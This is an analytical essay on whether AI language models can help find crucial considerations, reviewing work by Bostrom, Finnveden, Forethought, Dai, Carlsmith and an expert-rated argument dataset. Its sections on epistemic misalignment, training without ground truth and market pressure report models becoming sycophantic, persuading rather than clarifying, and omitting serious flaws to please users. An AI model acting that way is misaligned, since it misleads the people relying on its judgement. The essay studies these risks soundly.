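# Using AI to search for crucial considerations and neglected priorities

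## Crucial considerations, neglected priorities and how people search for them

A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn or sharply redirect a person's view of what to do if they took it into account. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2007 article, according to the *Crucial consideration* page on the EA Forum. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. A neglected priority is a problem that deserves far more attention than it gets, including problems that nobody has yet recognised. One discovery can be both, as the example of insect sentience shows. If insects are sentient, there are so many of them that the effect of human policies on insects might outweigh the effect on people. Someone who wants to raise total welfare would then have to rethink their plans, and insect welfare would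 become a priority that almost nobody works on. Since 2024 several researchers have proposed using AI language models to look for such ideas.

Bostrom's *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) explains the concept with the example of a hiker in a forest who has a map and a compass. The hiker is fine-tuning the route and deciding how much water to pour out to lighten the load, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle may be pointing anywhere, so all the adjustments to the bearing are worthless. Bostrom also gives a narrower definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. For them, a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, the subgoal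 can change but the utilitarian standard stays fixed. Bostrom keeps the looser definition as well, because a crucial consideration could also count against utilitarianism itself.

The research that looks for such ideas has no settled name. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Macrostrategy research* calls it macrostrategy, which covers exploring new issues, setting priorities among known ones and working out what future humanity should aim for. More narrowly, it is research on which large-scale actions and events most affect the long-run future. 80,000 Hours credits macrostrategy with several discoveries. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng helped start the field of wild animal welfare by asking whether it offered an unusually large opportunity to do good. Bostrom and Carl Shulman took up the moral status of AI systems while looking for neglected issues of enormous scale, and the subject is now on the agenda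 at the AI company Anthropic.

### A worked example: speed or safety

The best-known crucial consideration in this literature comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). It concerns a person who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible to exist and counts future lives as much as present ones. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, holds roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it therefore loses more than 10^13 potential lives. Hardly any charity can match the value of shortening that delay, so this person should apparently try to speed up technology.

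Bostrom then brings in the risk that humanity never gets there at all, because some catastrophe wipes it out or permanently cripples its prospects. He gives the argument in words, but a line of algebra makes the working easier to follow. Let p be the probability that humanity eventually settles the galaxies, L the number of years for which their resources last, d the delay before settlement, and v the value of one settled year. Then

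expected value = p × v × (L − d).

Cutting the delay by one year adds p × v. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × v × (L − d). Since p cannot exceed 1, and d is tiny beside L, one percentage point is worth at least about 0.01 × L years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years. If L is one billion, one percentage point is worth at least about 10 million years of delay, the minimum Bostrom gives. By the same calculation, settling a decade sooner is worth no more than a one-in-100-million increase in the chance of survival. Bostrom concludes that this person should put safety ahead of speed.

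The conclusion reverses because of a new premise, that a catastrophe means losing billions of years, whereas the delays anyone can realistically affect last years or decades. The person's values and the estimate of lives lost per second stay the same. If L were 100 years, the conclusion would not reverse, because a percentage point of risk would be worth about one year of delay.

That premise can be challenged. According to a forum summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that the argument needs a "time of perils", a period of high risk now followed by very low risk later. He examines three arguments for this and finds none of them convincing. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 10% per century, a civilisation could expect to survive only about nine more centuries, rather than the billions of years used in the calculation.

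Economists have questioned a different step, the assumption that going faster does nothing for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster development might lower the total risk. First, it shortens the time that humanity spends at each level of technology. If some level carries a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, a society that stays there for 50 years runs a total risk of about 5%, and one that passes through in 25 years runs about half that. Second, faster growth makes people richer sooner, and richer societies will give up more for safety. In the Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) version, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, provided that some risky technology already exists. But the 2024 version includes two important exceptions, in which acceleration can raise risk because policy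 fails badly enough or because acceleration itself adds to the danger. People who worry about hurried AI development have the second exception in mind.

The conclusion also depends on whose interests count. In 2003 Bostrom noted that someone who cares mainly about people who will exist anyway should give more weight to speed, since those people will die of old age if the technology comes late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) analyzes this case, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, whenever x is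 below about 97%. The only choice in this model is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the risk over time, some delay is often better, but usually only a few years. He leaves an analysis that counts all possible future people for later work, so the paper doesn't retract the 2003 argument. But a reader who moved from the 2003 argument to the 2026 one would change priorities without learning any new fact about technology.

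### Why such ideas are hard to find

Bostrom calls a series of crucial considerations that point in alternating directions a deliberation ladder. His main example, partly drawn from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, asks whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises better medicine and cleaner energy, so yes. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so no. Someone will build it anyway, and it's better that responsible people do, so yes. Those people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so no. But nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish, so yes, and immediately. Superintelligence might remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, so no. Finally, Bostrom considers that open opposition would alienate the scientists involved, and that a small group might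 do better to befriend them. He sees no reason to think that the ladder stops there. Finding one crucial consideration is therefore informative, but the next one may reverse its conclusion.

People who search for crucial considerations seldom get evidence that settles whether they are right. Bostrom observes that billions of people have tried to live a healthy life with a happy family and have received a great deal of feedback on what works, but nobody has had feedback on how to influence the next billion years. 80,000 Hours similarly says this work lacks clear feedback loops and often concerns AI systems and political conditions that don't exist yet.

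Mistakes can then do harm before anyone notices them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of overpopulation fears, which predate the term "macrostrategy" and were greatly exaggerated. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted imminent famine, and its readers would have had good reason at the time to call overpopulation a neglected priority. Afterwards, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of access to water, ration cards and medical care, and China later introduced its one-child policy.

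Few people do this work. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute, which employed such researchers, have both closed.

These researchers disagree about whether they still make large discoveries. In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, Max_Daniel (2020) asked EA Forum users for major insights found since 2015. (Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.) Tobias Baumann answered that there had been none, though plenty of smaller insights and refinements. Lukas Gloor listed several candidates, including the long-term risk from malevolent people in power. Max_Daniel suspected that the easy discoveries had already been made and that further progress would need specialists and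 a division of labour. These are the opinions of a few forum users from six years ago, so I wouldn't use them to estimate the number of major insights.

The thread shows how hard it is to establish that an idea is new. Michael Dickens credited Philip Trammell with a novel argument that patient donors should hold on to their money because most people discount the future too steeply. Carl Shulman replied that people had discussed this since before effective altruism existed. Trammell asked for sources, received an old blog post, and said that it made a different point. Much of the earlier discussion had taken place in private correspondence.

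### Generation and selection

Searching for crucial considerations takes two steps, generating candidate ideas and selecting the ones that are sound and important. MichaelA, a commenter in Max_Daniel's thread, made much the same division. He guessed that research organisations contribute most by screening, because there might be very many potentially important insights and most people can't easily tell which are correct.

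When good ideas are rare, generating many candidates is of little use without a strict way of choosing among them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 candidate in 100 is sound, and that a judge accepts 90% of the sound ones and rejects 90% of the rest. From 1,000 candidates, the judge accepts 9 sound ideas and 99 unsound ones, so only about 1 accepted idea in 12 is sound. Generating 10,000 candidates yields more sound ideas but leaves that proportion the same. If the judge instead rejects 99% of the unsound ideas, nearly half of the accepted ideas are sound.

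Language models could help with both generation and selection. For generation, a person could describe a plan and ask a model for every reason it might backfire, or give it the top rung of a deliberation ladder and ask for the next one. A model could also carry an argument from one field to another. Bostrom remarks that his nanotechnology ladder could serve as a template for other technologies with benefits and dangers, and a model could try it on a hundred of them, which would be tedious for a person. For selection, a model could check the algebra in an argument like the one above, search old papers and forum posts for earlier versions of an idea, write the best objection it can find, or score a long list so that people need to read only the top entries.

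Selection is also difficult because some candidates are what Bostrom calls crucial consideration components. Such an idea changes nothing by itself but might become decisive in combination with another that nobody has found yet. A judge who keeps only the candidates that change someone's plans today will discard these components.

### Conceptual questions and ground truth

Selection is easier for questions whose answers people can check conclusively. Mathematicians can settle whether a set of requirements for a voting system is contradictory, because someone can write a proof and others can check it line by line. The proof provides ground truth, a known correct answer against which to score a system's output. Nobody has a comparable way to check the claim that utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

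Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call questions of the latter sort conceptual, meaning that they have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution. People can still make progress on them by considering and debating arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues think it is easier to judge an argument for or against utilitarianism than to judge utilitarianism itself, so they collected expert ratings of arguments.

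Most crucial considerations mix empirical and conceptual questions. In the example of speed and safety, anyone can check that 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. Whether faster growth lowers the risk of extinction is an empirical question on which evidence is scarce. Whether possible future people count as much as existing ones is a conceptual question, and the practical advice depends on the answer. A model that is excellent at the algebra could still be unreliable on the conclusion.

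### How developers train a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, and ground truth matters in the later ones. In pretraining, they have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. The model learns facts, styles and patterns of argument this way. The text presumably contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning, as Cooper and colleagues note, and a model must imitate both to predict it well.

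Developers then train the model on feedback about its own answers. People may compare answers and mark the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Feedback can also be automatic. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run computer code to see whether it passes its tests, and the developers then reinforce whatever succeeded. Automatic feedback costs little, and a model can't easily win it through flattery. Cooper and colleagues point out that the rapid recent progress of so-called reasoning models came on tasks with verifiable feedback, such as coding and mathematics.

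For conceptual questions no such program exists, so the signal has to come from a person's judgment or another model's. Cooper and colleagues suggest that training a model more aggressively to please its users could make it sycophantic and worse at judging arguments. Safety training could also make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, a skill they consider essential to philosophy. They offer both as possibilities, since companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to predict its effects. The second effect would hinder the search for crucial considerations, because finding one often begins with doubting something that nearly everyone accepts.

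## The arguments for and against relying on AI for this search

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas* (January 2024) lists projects for a world in which AI transforms society within about ten years. Finnveden, a researcher, thinks AI could make people much better at finding out what is true. AI labour would be cheap, so researchers could investigate far more questions thoroughly. They could also control what a system has read, which nobody can do with a person, and then test whether it correctly answers questions whose answers it has never seen. He also warns that AI could become better than any human at persuasion, and that people might ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible. Some of those views may be correct, so these people might never hear a consideration that ought to change their minds.

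One reason to put off the hard questions is that AI will be able to answer them later. Finnveden calls this one of the best arguments against working on them today, but he points out that AI may create the problems before it becomes good at analysing them. He therefore wants to speed up AI's ability to analyse such questions relative to its ability to produce risky new technology. Forecasting and philosophy come first on his list. The philosophical questions include which digital minds deserve moral consideration, and when a person should keep deliberating or lock in a view. One tool he suggests would search a large amount of information about a person's views for contradictions. A person who learns that two of their views contradict each other has to give up at least one, so this tool would come close to searching for crucial considerations directly.

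Finnveden acknowledges that much of philosophy has no ground truth. He suggests finding methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to questions without known answers. As an example, he cites Tom Davidson's proposal to train an AI system to spot arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. Experimenters could train the system only on questions they can check, but it might then warn a reader about the same kind of argument in ethics. Several later proposals also depend on methods carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

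Finnveden narrowed the list that August in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). AI for epistemics means work on AI systems and tools that help people form true beliefs and reason well. He looks for projects with lasting benefits that meet two conditions: greater computing power wouldn't solve the problem anyway, and industry isn't already putting huge effort into it. Making AI systems better general agents fails the second condition. He thinks experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth in hard-to-verify areas meet both.

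He argues that this work could help people avoid mistakes. Very few powerful people want AI to take over, so he expects most of the risk to come from people who underestimate it. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about that risk, his probability of a takeover would more than halve. He also argues that understanding the world may lag behind building new technology, because builders typically get better feedback from experiments, can use more precise mathematical models, and work on problems that tend to be more self-contained and less political.

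### A competition on automating philosophy

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* defines philosophy roughly as looking for answers by thinking when nobody can observe them, and wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A plan can be smart without being wise if each step follows cleverly from the last and the whole still defeats its original purpose. Someone with such a plan needs a crucial consideration. Cotton-Barratt invited entrants to imagine a "science of philosophy", in which experimenters withhold known answers from a model and test which methods help it reach them. He also asked whether the problem might be solved by default.

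The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges had planned a first prize of $10,000 but changed the prize amounts to fit their assessments. They paid $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000 to the top four and $500 each to ten others.

Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize, argues that much of wisdom comes from "amortised optimisation", which means solving a problem by applying the results of past experience, stored in habits, traditions and books. Direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the spot. Training gives a language model a large store of past results, and Laine thinks AI could help people avoid strategic errors, for example by running simulations. But he says that one kind of strategic error, having the wrong paradigm, seems hard to solve with AI. Many crucial considerations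 correct a wrong paradigm, so his conclusion counts against the more ambitious hopes for this search.

David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected to Laine's account because it describes wisdom partly as something whose reasoning people can't see. He asked whether anyone should want systems whose apparently deep insights people trust without transparent reasoning behind them. Manley considers reasoning that others can follow essential to the kind of wisdom worth building. If a model identifies a crucial consideration and recommends that a foundation abandon its main programme, the trustees need an argument they can examine, because the model has no track record they could rely on instead.

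Another judge, the philosopher Bradford Saad, recognized many of the interesting ideas in Thane Ruthenis's essay, which won $6,000. He had already met them in the writings of the Rationalists, an online community with a long interest in reasoning and AI. He suspected that he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality if he hadn't known those writings. Expert judges would have a harder time assessing the originality of a language model's ideas, since the model was trained on far more text than any of them has read.

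### From model quality to ground truth

By 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that had published Finnveden's second essay, was sketching specific products. Its *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes a search box that returns probabilities as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Another tool would give everyone professional-grade political analysis, so that people could see when someone in power is acting out of self-interest. The tool closest to a search for crucial considerations would let people explore the likely consequences of a course of action through stories about possible futures, and see how those stories change under different assumptions.

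Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) considers what happens when AI does most of the work of building such tools. Two years earlier, the main limit was the quality of the underlying models. Forethought judges that many useful tools could now run on existing models, and that people lack them mainly because nobody has done the development work. But AI is taking over more and more of that work, including engineering, product design and the design of experiments. Anyone with a large budget for computing power may soon be able to use it to develop tools, and then something else will limit progress.

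Forethought expects three limits to matter more. The first is computing power, which would favour rich companies and governments. The second is adoption, because a good tool won't help if the right people don't trust it enough to use it. The third is ground truth, which developers have plenty of for coding but often lack for tools that help people think. Forethought says the argument holds even if AI only greatly speeds up human researchers without replacing them.

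Developers can build a moderately useful tool without ground truth, because the model inside it generally has sensible judgement. Making the tool excellent is harder. Developers could pay experts to judge its answers, but this becomes relatively more expensive as AI makes everything else cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool needs 1,000 hours of engineering and 100 hours of expert judgement, so expert judgement is about 9% of the work. If AI cuts the engineering to the equivalent of 10 hours, expert judgement becomes about 91% of the work, and a developer in a hurry has a strong reason to skip it.

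### Epistemic misalignment

Forethought calls the resulting danger epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth in ways that their users fail to detect. The mechanism is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. As an invented example, suppose that a judge's rating of an argument is the sum of its soundness and its polish, that the two follow independent bell curves, and that polish has twice the spread of soundness. Variance is the square of the spread, so soundness accounts for one fifth of the variance in ratings. Among arguments rated far above average, soundness will on average account for only a fifth of the excess.

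Training a model on these ratings will make its arguments somewhat sounder and much more polished. But if the model can gain polish by leaving out caveats that a sound argument needs, further training may make its arguments less sound while the ratings keep rising.

Forethought considers this danger greatest in conceptual research. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, so developers can keep improving forecasting tools without severe problems of this kind. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a conceptual clarification clarifies anything or is merely satisfying. People judge this badly in real time, so training that rewards whatever users find helpful could easily teach models to persuade rather than clarify. The risk seems especially high for crucial considerations, because an argument that overturns someone's plans is exciting to read whether or not it is sound, and a model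 trained on readers' reactions could learn to produce such arguments.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar argument about using AI to automate research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many tasks in that field lack clear criteria, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The institute also expects AI systems to make errors that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers' experience of human mistakes may not help much.

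The mistakes could be very large. Forethought's example is a civilisation that hands the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreats conscious ones. This could happen even if nobody had built a system that seeks power. The arguments for these effects are plausible, but neither Forethought nor UK AISI gives a measurement of how large the effects are for conceptual questions.

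### Trust lock-in

People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others use. This is usually harmless, but it could keep a bad tool in place, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. Someone with an agenda might build an assistant that seems neutral but quietly promotes that agenda. Forethought thinks a mediocre tool that arrives early and gains users is perhaps a more likely cause. Its maker would have commercial reasons to make it recommend itself and criticize its rivals, and people who rely on it would still be asking it which tool to use when a better one appeared.

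Finnveden saw an opportunity in the same mechanism. In his January 2024 list, he wrote that reputations take a long time to build, so a good organisation that starts early may gain a semi-permanent advantage. He added that people might agree to trust a method before anyone knows which side of a controversy it will favour, but that this chance disappears once the method starts to contradict them.

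Forethought also recommends getting early versions of some tools into use, and recognises that this might conflict with avoiding lock-in. It replies that some tool will come first in any case, and that it could be bad if the people most worried about lock-in were the ones who held back. This is reasonable for forecasting, where a bad tool builds up a visibly bad record. It is much weaker for conceptual research, where Forethought worries that people may adopt tools too easily, before anyone has a good way to tell whether they help. An early conceptual tool could keep its lead for years without anyone showing that it helps.

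### What Forethought would do now

Some of Forethought's proposals are for work to start immediately, because it takes human time that extra AI labour won't shorten. People could collect many human judgements about what wise decisions look like. Research groups could record their internal discussions, so that a later model can learn how researchers work as well as what they publish. This could matter a good deal for macrostrategy, since no model could have had access to the private correspondence in which people discussed patient giving.

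Forethought also suggests research on self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Self-play works very well in board games because the rules determine who has won, so more computing power gives the system more practice with reliable feedback. Two copies of a model could argue about population ethics, but the rules of argument don't determine a winner. If another model decides, both copies will learn to exploit whatever errors that judge makes. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this problem, but it wants researchers to look for training loops that they have reason to believe lead to the truth, and to study how such loops could fail. One reason to start now is that models may be able to learn a great deal from a good loop before they can invent one.

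It proposes open auditing to address trust lock-in. Outsiders would inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, leaving a record for people to consult when they disagree about which tools to trust. Finnveden's August essay suggests checking, for example, whether a system contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with it. Audits like these could expose a tool that favours its maker. They would be much less useful for judging whether a new moral argument is correct, because the test of people's answers only works where somebody knows the right ones.

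### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that we don't understand what philosophers are doing when they succeed. He calls the study of this question metaphilosophy. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as a slow way of working on confusing questions that have no established method. Philosophers propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments with no fixed stopping point, whereas in mathematics a proof settles the debate.

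Dai compares philosophy to a kind of theoretical computer that may keep revising its earlier output. Such a machine solves a problem if it eventually reaches the right answer and stops changing it, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is final. Bostrom's ladder of considerations about nanotechnology has the same feature, since the advice changes at each rung and nothing shows which rung is the last.

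He then divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose new ideas and arguments (generation), evaluate existing ones (selection), and change how they do both in response to what they have encountered. Dai sees the appeal of training a model only to evaluate arguments, then using ordinary optimisation to search for the ones it rates highest. He allows that this could work out well, but it leaves out the other two parts, which he thinks would be very hard to capture with machine learning. There is too little training data on how people come up with new philosophical ideas, and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's head.

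One reader proposed a method that doesn't need a theory. Researchers could build successively better models of philosophical reasoning and compare them with each other and with careful human reasoning. If the models' conclusions kept agreeing as the models improved, people could choose an action that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai answered that the models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody has discovered yet, so nobody would think to test the models on them. This reply is strong for crucial considerations, because a search for them is supposed to find problems that people haven't thought of.

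In a later comment on the EA Forum, Dai says that settling questions about values seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it, though he invites other ideas. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says it is likely that some risks, such as mistreating conscious AI systems, will remain unacceptably high without a pause in AI development that might last decades. Someone can accept his diagnosis without the remedy, because people have made ethical decisions for thousands of years without a theory of how philosophy works, and they could use a model as one more fallible adviser. His worry applies most to people who plan to let AI make the decision.

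### Can good judges train better ones?

The most developed optimistic reply is *Can AI do philosophy?*, an August 2026 guest essay for Forethought by Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. Adelstein puts the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The main evidence is that people already seem to know things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they pass out of sight for ever. Evolution never selected people for getting philosophy right, but selection for survival and reproduction also produced a general ability to reason. Superintelligent systems might pick up philosophical ability in the same way. Adelstein regards this as uncertain, because careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent, which would leave it wrong if it started from the wrong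 intuitions.

Two of the plans in the essay rely on more than hope. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to produce systems that are somewhat better at philosophy than the human graders. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write, which most readers of a great philosopher have some experience of doing.

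It also depends on what happens to errors. In *AI for AI for Epistemics* Forethought asks how anyone can ensure that subtle errors in the first judges shrink as the process continues. A little algebra makes the condition precise. Let E be the error in one generation's standards, r the fraction of it that the next generation inherits, and e the new error that each generation adds. Then

next generation's error = r × E + e.

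If each generation adds an error of e and inherits half of the previous generation's error (r = 0.5), the total never rises above 2e, however many generations there are. If it inherits all of the error (r = 1), the total after ten generations is 10e. If it magnifies what it inherits by a fifth (r = 1.2), the total after ten generations is about 26e. The error therefore stays within a limit only if each generation corrects at least part of what it inherits (r < 1), and nobody can measure r directly without knowing the right answers. In Forethought's September 2026 interview with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

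Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them where they agree. Agreement would be some evidence that they are right, but models trained on much the same text could also agree because they learned the same mistakes from it.

The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, whom Finnveden had thanked for many of the ideas in his first list. Developers would build several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple theories. Developers would test the systems on forecasting, mathematics and physical science, then ask the most successful ones questions whose answers nobody can check. This applies Finnveden's step from checkable to uncheckable questions on a much larger scale.

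Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about physics might not work best for ethics, where the answer may depend on having the right starting intuition. In the case of speed and safety, an excellent record would give people some reason to believe a system's answer about the effect of growth on risk. But it would be very weak evidence that the system was right about how much possible future people count, which none of the tests covered. Still, Shulman's plan would rule out systems that reason badly about everything, which is a large improvement on choosing a model for its prose.

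### Philosophy as an exchange between people

Some philosophers reject the aim these plans share. Dan Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, published on the blog Leiter Reports in August 2026, attacks the idea that philosophers exist to accumulate important truths, and that it therefore doesn't matter who or what finds them. He says that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia and that the same theories keep returning after supposedly being refuted. He considers philosophy closer to literature than to science. In his view, a philosopher's work expresses a particular person's history and outlook, and conversation with other philosophers is an essential part of it, which colleagues who work alone with a chatbot have given up.

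Readers disputed Kaufman's history. One pointed out that philosophers used to ask whether matter consists of atoms and whether the organised complexity of living things requires a designer, and that such questions have largely left philosophy because of the enormous progress made on them. Kaufman's list of permanent disputes may therefore contain only the questions that haven't been settled yet. Another reader asked whether the value of a book such as Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* lies in its effect on readers or in how Dennett came to write it. If it lies in the effect, whether AI can do philosophy depends on whether it can write texts that good, and this reader thought it couldn't yet.

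Kaufman's argument is strongest for academic philosophers, who may value the conversation for its own sake. Someone searching for crucial considerations has to decide what to do. If a model correctly warns a foundation that its programme will backfire, the people the programme would have harmed benefit whether or not the staff enjoyed a philosophical discussion. But part of the objection also applies to practical decisions. A reader of Forethought's sketches with experience of scenario planning argued that much of its value comes from getting the relevant people together to think about the future for a while. If a machine does the planning, decision-makers may lose the skill, and may consider only the options the machine offers, missing those that depend on their own unwritten knowledge. That would make them worse at selection, on which the whole search depends.

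In the discussion on Leiter Reports, a commenter named A.B. Jimenez-Cordero also suggested a more modest role for AI. On this view, philosophers accumulate knowledge of arguments, such as which objections a theory faces and which versions of it fail. Much of their work is testing a claim against one objection after another, or varying a theory and seeing how the new version does. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this because the main difficulty is the number of combinations. A reader of Forethought's newsletter likewise expects AI to help more by doing a vast amount of clerical work than by having more insights. That work would consist of tracing where claims come from and gathering the best arguments on each side.

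People can check more of a model's work when it maps known objections. They can open a paper it cites and see whether the objection is there, without deciding whether the objection succeeds. A good map would also have helped in the dispute between Trammell and Shulman, at least with whatever had appeared in print. It would help less with considerations that nobody has recognised, although seeing all the known objections in one place might help a person notice a gap.

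### Would market pressure be enough?

By Finnveden's own conditions, charitable money should go elsewhere if companies are going to make models good at conceptual work anyway. Commenters on Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) discussed whether companies will do so. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. He hopes a large amount of such research would then help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual.

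One commenter replied that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work, so companies will have to make models good at it. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the molecules that carry signals between them, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. The commenter thought one figure rested on a mistaken assumption that the researchers had probably never noticed. Repeating both experiments would produce the same two numbers. To make progress, someone has to suspect that one group isn't measuring what it thinks it is, and a company that wants AI to do biology needs a model that can do this.

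Carlsmith agreed about conceptual thinking, but he defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions. Biologists could probably test the suspicion about neurotransmitters too. He therefore expects market pressure to help with the parts of alignment research that resemble biology or computer science, but not with the parts that resemble philosophy and futurism, where evaluation is harder and people's track record is worse.

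Another commenter contrasted philosophy with geology. Some geologists could see early on, from indirect hints, that continents move, and they persuaded the others by collecting more and more direct evidence until denial became untenable. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. A company that trains models on expert approval would therefore train them partly on those people's mistakes.

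On crucial considerations, Carlsmith is mostly right. Companies will pay for models that notice hidden assumptions, do algebra and know the literature. These abilities help with generating considerations and with part of selecting among them, so targeted funding would add little to them. But a company can't learn from commercial success whether its model is right about the moral status of digital minds, since customers don't know either. The pursuit of revenue might even make models less accurate if customers prefer answers that please them, as Cooper and colleagues feared. The case for targeted effort is therefore strongest for work on evaluation and training signals, along the lines of Forethought's proposals, and weak for building another general research assistant.

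The first commenter added a point that is especially relevant to this search. If a researcher asks a model whether a paper is missing any key conceptual piece and the model names one, the researcher can usually check it. The researcher can't check a reply that nothing is missing, and the commenter reported that language models sometimes fail to mention serious confusions in a theory out of eagerness to please. Another participant proposed a lower standard, that a model should be not much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. Carlsmith doubted that the problem differs much from asking a model for a better design of AI system. In engineering, though, a competitor who finds the better design exposes the omission and takes the customers. When a model fails to mention a consideration that should have redirected a foundation's spending, the foundation carries on as before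 because nothing reveals the omission.

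## Tests of philosophical reasoning judged by experts

A foundation that asks a model for considerations needs to know how well the model tells good ones from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to test this by comparing a model's ratings of arguments with the experts' ratings. Each item pairs a position, which is a short text that argues for something, with a critique of it. The September 2025 version, which they posted online in July 2026, has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, ethics, politics and decision theory (the study of rational choice). Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Most of the positions come from books, magazines, blogs and forums.

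Cooper and colleagues rate arguments rather than conclusions, partly because few of philosophy's big debates have ended, yet people on both sides often agree about which arguments matter. Textbooks, too, mostly teach the arguments. Cooper and colleagues add that an argument is easier to judge in context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that the theory runs into trouble when amounts of welfare are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice hasn't mentioned infinity, but nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases. A rater can see this without having a view on whether utilitarianism is true.

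### What the raters score

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. A short critique of a short position takes them about 5 to 15 minutes.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
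| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength matter most. The overall score starts from their product, which the rater then adjusts for insight, clarity and mistakes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. If X turned out to be false, the chance of Z would drop to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack only makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5, and the product is 1/6. That matches the proportional fall in the chance of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

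Raters often score a critique's centrality and strength differently but still roughly agree on the product of the two. For example, one position praises approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. Finnveden, who also rated some of the critiques, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are about 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave it 0.35 overall.

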